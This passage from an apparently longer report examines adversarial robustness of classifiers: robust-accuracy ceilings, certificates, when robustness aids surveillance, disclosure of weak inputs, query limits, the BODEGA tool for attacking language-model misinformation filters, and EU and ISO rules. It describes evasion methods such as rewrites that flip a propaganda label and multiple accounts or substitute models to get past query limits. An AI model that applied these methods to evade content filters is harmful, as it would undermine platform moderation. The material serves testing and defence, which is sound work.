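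Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, estimated a lower ceiling. They used labels from many people to measure how ambiguous each CIFAR-10 image is and found that the images the best networks get wrong are, on average, about twice as ambiguous as the test images overall. Assuming that this remains true, they put the highest achievable accuracy under attack at about 82 percent for any classifier that gets at least 8 percent of unaltered images wrong. The figure is not a proven limit, because it depends on a search for the set of errors that does the least damage under attack. If the search missed the best set, the figure is too low. The estimate also doesn't apply to the 2024 record holder, which gets only 6.3 percent of unaltered images wrong.

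If designers cannot repair a weakness, they can have the classifier abstain. When Zhang and Evans removed the 2 percent of test images with the most ambiguous labels, one network's accuracy under attack rose from 59.5 to 60.4 percent, close to the maximum possible 60.7 percent. The gain is small, and a deployed classifier would have to predict which images are ambiguous, because nobody has labelled the images it receives.

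Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a reason why the problem persists. They started from random-noise images and adjusted each one until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90 percent confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural images of one class vary in only about 10 by the same measure. If the images that a network classifies as "cat" fill nearly the whole space, every picture of a dog is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer dimensions when the network was more robust, but even for the best networks the number was far above that for natural images.

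The method itself may partly produce this correlation. A fragile network classifies a noise image as a cat after a tiny adjustment, so the adjusted images remain almost as varied as the noise they came from. The high dimension is then another sign of fragility and not necessarily its cause. Either way, designers can measure the dimension, but the result doesn't show them how to reduce it.

### Certificates as a design goal

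A robustness certificate would give designers a more stable goal than an attack score, which can fall whenever someone invents a better attack. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certification ends the cycle of attack and defence, and that resistance to small perturbations is a minimum requirement wherever security matters. It also suggests that accuracy, robustness and certification may not fundamentally conflict.

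So far, certified networks have often been less accurate on unaltered images. One 2020 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.2 percent, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy only to 32.6 percent, so the proof is almost as strong as it could be. But the network classifies only 44.7 percent of unaltered images correctly. It is an old, five-layer network, so it does not show that certification must reduce accuracy.

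Cullen and colleagues warn that users may read too much into certificates, and they also identify practical problems for designers. Research papers seldom compare the computing time and memory that different kinds of certificate require, and most test on a few standard image collections that may not resemble the designer's data. A certified radius is also hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the designer's own inputs usually are, since a radius of 2 means little if images of different classes are often 1 apart.

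These criticisms are compatible with the 2023 argument. A certificate can be a useful minimum requirement during design even if it doesn't help an operator determine whether a particular input is genuine. It is most useful when the certified perturbations resemble those in the inputs the classifier will receive.

### When a more robust classifier does harm

Some classifiers do harm when they work well. Zhang and Evans write in their ethics statement that greater robustness benefits society in most applications, such as autonomous vehicles and malware detection, but may have negative effects in others, such as face recognition, where confusing a classifier can be useful. Albert and colleagues developed this argument in "Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning" (2020), warning that defences against adversarial attacks can help those in power suppress dissent.

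Suppose that a government that punishes protesters uses cameras to identify people at a demonstration, and the system fails to identify 30 percent of those who wear a certain patterned scarf. The government estimates the system's robustness, discovers the weakness, adds photographs of people in similar scarves to the training data and retrains. The design loop works as intended. The failure rate drops to 3 percent, so the government can now identify nine out of ten of the people whom the scarf would have protected.

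In safety-critical uses, by contrast, the people whom the classifier affects usually want it to be robust. A pedestrian, for example, wants a car to detect them even when there is dirt on its camera lens. Wang and colleagues simulated this situation with handwritten digits by weighting a missed 8 a hundred times as heavily as other mistakes. Under noise, a network trained normally had a loss several orders of magnitude higher than one trained on noise. They also describe a medical classifier that withstands every perturbation on 80 percent of scans but often fails under ordinary scanner noise on the rest. Patients would be better off with one that withstands 95 percent of random perturbations overall, even if it resists deliberate attacks on far fewer scans.

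Even in face recognition, a classifier's fragility can harm people as well as protect them. If noise easily confuses a system, it may also match a blurred photograph to the wrong person, who could then be arrested. People who rely on a disguise usually cannot test it against the system they want to evade, and the operator can retrain the system without telling them. Legal limits on who may use face recognition would protect people more reliably than a weak classifier. But where a government ignores such limits, the classifier's weakness may be the only protection people have, and a better robustness estimator helps remove that protection.

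## Publishing, restricting and reporting robustness estimates

Anyone who estimates a classifier's robustness has to decide how much to publish. A release can include the estimator's method and code, a named classifier's score, or the certificates and weak inputs for particular cases. The risk of releasing each depends on who could produce it anyway and whether the classifier's owner can act on it before others do.

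### When publication helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out when publishing research prevents more misuse than it causes. Attackers gain from a publication if they can use the knowledge and would not have had it otherwise. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication, an effective fix exists and the fix spreads easily.

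Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in mechanical locks that a researcher published in 2003. He showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

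"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The main reason it gives is that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This reason is weak for classifiers, which are digital systems that their owners can replace.

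The owner of an online spam filter can install a new version as quickly as a software patch, but may not be able to produce one that fixes a published weakness. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, and retraining is expensive. Classifiers inside cameras or medical devices can also be slow to update. Publishing weaknesses is therefore harder to justify for classifiers than for ordinary software, though easier than for master keys.

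### Methods, scores and weak inputs

Publishing an estimator's method gives skilled attackers little, because they could rebuild most estimators from the published statistics literature. Importance splitting dates from 1951, and the index behind the Taylor estimator dates from 1969. Publishing code helps less skilled attackers more, because they could not write it themselves. But designers can also use the code to test their classifiers, and they don't have to wait for someone else to make repairs. Open publication therefore seems right for most estimators.

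The exception is an estimator that makes weak classifiers look safe. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that their framework also applies to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. In such cases the technology itself is flawed, so researchers can fix the flaw before release. They can test an estimator on classifiers with known weaknesses and state where it fails.

Deciding whether to publish a score for a named classifier is harder. Anyone who can see a service's class scores can calculate its GREAT Score, so keeping it secret achieves little. If the classifier is private, perhaps only its owner could have produced the score. A low score can attract attackers, and the owner may need months to raise it. But buyers can act on it immediately by choosing another product or having a person check doubtful decisions. This is a good reason to publish the score even when no repair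 exists, after giving the owner time to prepare.

Publishing the specific inputs that fool a classifier carries the most risk, because an attacker needs no skill to submit an image that someone else has already shown to work. The classifier's owner can block that exact image within hours, but slightly different versions will probably still succeed. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, expect attacks on a classifier built on the language model BERT to work on other classifiers built on it. A tester who warns only one company may therefore leave others exposed.

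Certificates can also guide attacks, but anyone with the model can calculate them. A company can avoid helping people who don't have the model by publishing the share of test images certified at a few fixed radii, but not the radius for each image.

People who publish risky material often argue that someone else would soon have published it, or that it adds little to what is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe reject both arguments and ask researchers which decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule is useful for lists of weak inputs, since each researcher could otherwise excuse a small addition to a large collection. It is less convincing for estimators that resemble existing attack software, because that software will remain public and withholding one more testing tool would mainly inconvenience designers.

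### What researchers say about their own estimators

Researchers who publish estimators differ in how much they say about possible harm. Tit and colleagues write that the limits of robustness assessments should "always be clearly established" and that their dependence on data should be made explicit, but they only partly follow this advice. In the abstract, they describe their guarantees as "non-asymptotic" in the sample size. They mention only later, in a remark after a proposition, that the guarantees require infinitely many refreshing moves.

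Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, mention only benefits. They point out that stickers on a stop sign can fool a car's classifier, and they present their score as a more accurate way to measure robustness. They don't consider that a more robust classifier can do harm, for example when it is used to surveil protesters.

The paper defines the robustness radius as a worst-case distance but estimates it by trying up to 5,000 random directions at each length. For a two-class linear classifier of 784-pixel digits, the best of 5,000 random directions typically reaches the decision boundary at between seven and eight times the true minimum distance. The impact statement would have been a good place to warn readers that the measured radius does not describe protection against an attacker.

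Przybyła and colleagues released a testing tool, BODEGA, for classifiers that detect misinformation. It covers four tasks: recognising propaganda, highly partisan news, rumours and false claims. The tool runs an attack that rewrites a text until the classifier changes its decision, and then scores the result:

BODEGA score = decision changed (1 or 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of spelling

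A high score means that a small rewrite was enough to change the classifier's label. In one example, the classifier had labelled a sentence as propaganda with 95 percent confidence. An attack tried 26 versions of the sentence, and replacing "Despite" with "Given" changed the label.

The BODEGA software is public, and Przybyła and colleagues describe how to use it to evaluate new attacks and to test a classifier before deployment. They argue that both uses can make text classification more reliable. BODEGA also gives its user every successful rewrite with the changes highlighted, which would be convenient for a propagandist. But it builds on OpenAttack, an existing public collection of attacks, and the classifiers supplied with it are research models. To attack a real platform, the propagandist would still need access to the platform's classifier or a good imitation of it.

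A tool that estimates robustness gives designers information they might not have guessed. Attacks on GEMMA, a family of large language models, were up to 27 percent more successful than attacks on the older and smaller BERT. A platform that upgraded to the newer model for its accuracy could have unknowingly made its filter easier to evade. This benefit to designers seems to justify releasing the tool, although publishing a list of rewrites that defeat a named platform's current filter would need more caution.

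### Hiding scores and limiting queries

A company that offers a classifier online can restrict what outsiders learn from it by returning only the predicted class, rounding the class scores or limiting the number of queries. These restrictions affect robustness estimators very differently.

If a classifier returns only the predicted class, outsiders can't use most robustness estimators. The GREAT Score, the Taylor estimator and CLEVER all need scores, or gradients that an outsider would have to work out from scores. Rare-event simulation also needs scores, because without them it can't distinguish between noisy copies that keep the original decision. Plain sampling still works because it only counts how often the decision changes.

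Rounding hinders some estimators and barely affects others. Suppose a two-class service rounds softmax confidences to the nearest percent, and a photograph has a margin of 2, which corresponds to a confidence of 88.1 percent. If the margin's gradient has length 1 and is spread evenly over the photograph's 3,072 values, changing one value from black to white moves the confidence by only 0.2 points. The service still reports 88 percent, so an outsider cannot recover the gradient one value at a time. They can still change many values together and look for larger effects, but this takes more queries. Rounding also blocks rare-event simulation at very confident decisions, because every margin above about 5.3 appears as 100 percent. But it shifts a GREAT Score by at most about 0.01, so anyone can still use the score to rank services.

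A limit on queries affects every estimator, in proportion to how many it needs. The table assumes a limit of 100 queries per day.

| Estimate | Needs scores | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score of one service | yes | 500 | 5 days |
| Last Particle test of one ImageNet photograph | yes | 1,037 to 1,537 on average | about two weeks |
| Plain sampling, to show a failure probability below 0.1 percent | no | 2,995 without a failure | 30 days |
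| Taylor estimate for one small photograph | yes | 3,073 | 31 days |
| Full CLEVER run for one small photograph | yes | 1.6 billion | over 40,000 years |

Przybyła and colleagues note that a classifier's score helps attackers more than its decision alone, and that limiting queries makes attacks much harder. BODEGA sets no such limit, but it records how many queries each attack used, so a designer can see which attacks a limit would stop. Przybyła and colleagues add that platforms currently reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, although European regulation may change this.

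Restrictions can hinder honest testers more than attackers. An attacker can open fifty accounts to get around a daily query limit, while a tester who respects the terms of service cannot. An attacker who knows the training data can also build a substitute classifier, query it as often as necessary and then try the most successful inputs on the real service, where only one has to work. A tester can build the same substitute, but its robustness is not evidence of the real classifier's robustness.

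Hiding a classifier's scores does not make it more robust. If outsiders cannot measure a weakness, the owner may learn of it only after an attack. A reasonable compromise is to give the public only the predicted class and give approved testers exact scores and a higher query limit. The owner should not choose all the testers, since it could exclude those most likely to find problems.

### Telling the owner first

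Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly warn the software's maker privately and publish later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. OpenAI borrowed the idea in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages. One critic of the delay, who had helped replicate the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

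A month may be enough for a classifier's owner to block inputs known to cause errors and send similar ones to a person for review. It may be too short for retraining, and a longer delay does not guarantee a complete repair. Suppose a tester reports 100 images that the classifier gets wrong, and the retrained classifier handles 70 of them correctly. The other 30 will still cause errors on the day of publication, whether the tester waits one month or six. The tester could publish the score and a general description of the weakness after an agreed period, but withhold the images that still cause errors. Publishing nothing until the repair is complete would let an owner delay publication indefinitely.

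Testers also need legal protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice instructed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. That policy does not prevent a company from suing testers or closing their accounts. It also concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether fog or sensor noise causes classifier errors.

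The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their outputs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article contains no exception for outsiders who test in good faith. A tester is therefore safer with written permission that specifies the classifier, the number of queries and the accounts they may use. The permission should also cover publication, because otherwise the owner could allow the test and then suppress a poor result.

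### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no estimator, but it directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The article's fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and its fifth covers attacks, including adversarial examples. A failure probability under realistic noise would be poor evidence of compliance with the fifth paragraph. It could support a claim of compliance with the fourth, but might not be sufficient. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that non-adversarial robustness often concerns shifts in the kind of data a system receives. Adding noise to last year's photographs,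 for example, does not show how a classifier will handle pictures from a new type of camera.

Developers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 13 of the Act also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which they have tested the system, and any known circumstances that could affect those levels. A single robustness score without its conditions would therefore be inadequate.

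These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The National Law Review reports that the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page gives 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS mentions delayed standards and guidance as part of background to the postponement.

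### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers statistical methods and is the most relevant to robustness estimators. The cited text of Part 3 is a draft dated 8 December 2025. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, and its wording could still change.

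The draft requires developers to document the system's intended domain of use and the unusual conditions the test covers. They must also set and justify a threshold before the test, which prevents them from choosing one they already know the classifier meets. The draft recommends another test when a developer moves a network to different hardware or changes its numerical precision, because either change can affect robustness even without retraining.

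Some of its guidance agrees with the evidence on individual estimators. It describes a method that estimates a local Lipschitz constant with extreme value theory, as CLEVER does. It advises developers to use such methods to compare models, not to assess one model in absolute terms. It also acknowledges that rare-event methods are not sound.

Other parts of the draft could mislead developers. It says rare-event methods can explore the entire input space, but a simulation explores only the regions its samples reach. It also treats low entropy (confident predictions) as a sign of robustness, although confidence is a poor guide to robustness. Finally, it calls a system robust if the probability of failure is below the chosen threshold, but that clause does not mention a confidence level, so a developer could estimate a probability of zero from 300 noisy copies and claim to meet a threshold of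 one in a million.

### What a robustness report should contain

A reader can judge whether an estimate is within its valid regime only if the report gives the conditions of the test. A useful report would include:

- **The classifier.** The report should identify the exact version, its numerical precision and any processing of the input. If the designer used randomized smoothing, it should state whether the result applies to the smoothed classifier or the base classifier.
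- **The quantity.** A distance needs a norm, and a failure probability needs a noise distribution and a noise level. The report should also explain why that noise resembles what the classifier will meet in use.
- **The inputs.** The report should state how many inputs the tester used, how they chose them and how they counted inputs that the classifier already got wrong. When Giraudon and colleagues split 100 CIFAR-10 images into an easier and a harder half, the average radius was about 2.6 times as large for the easier half.
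- **The type of result.** The reader needs to know whether a number is a proven bound, a statistical limit with a stated confidence or an estimate without either. For an asymptotic guarantee, the report should name the limit and give evidence that the test came close enough to it.
- **The settings.** For Last Particle, these are the number of particles, the critical probability, the error level and the number of refreshing moves. Changing the moves from 40 to 400 could turn a pass into a fail.
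- **The checks.** The report should compare the estimate with plain sampling and a strong attack, and include any disagreements and unknown results. If it counts adversarial texts, a person should have read a sample of them. Przybyła and colleagues examined some of BODEGA's highest-scoring rewrites and found that 17.5 percent had changed the meaning too much to count as successes.
- **The omissions.** If the tester has withheld weak inputs, the report should give their number and general type, and state who has received them.

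For the linear classifier with a margin of 2, a short report on one input might read: "Version 3, in 32-bit arithmetic, kept its decision on all 10,000 copies of this input with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to every coordinate. The failure probability under this noise is below 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. An attack changed the decision at a Euclidean distance of 2. We have no certificate for smaller perturbations and did not test other inputs or other kinds of noise." A buyer who needs a failure probability below one in a million can see that the test would need about 300 times as many copies.
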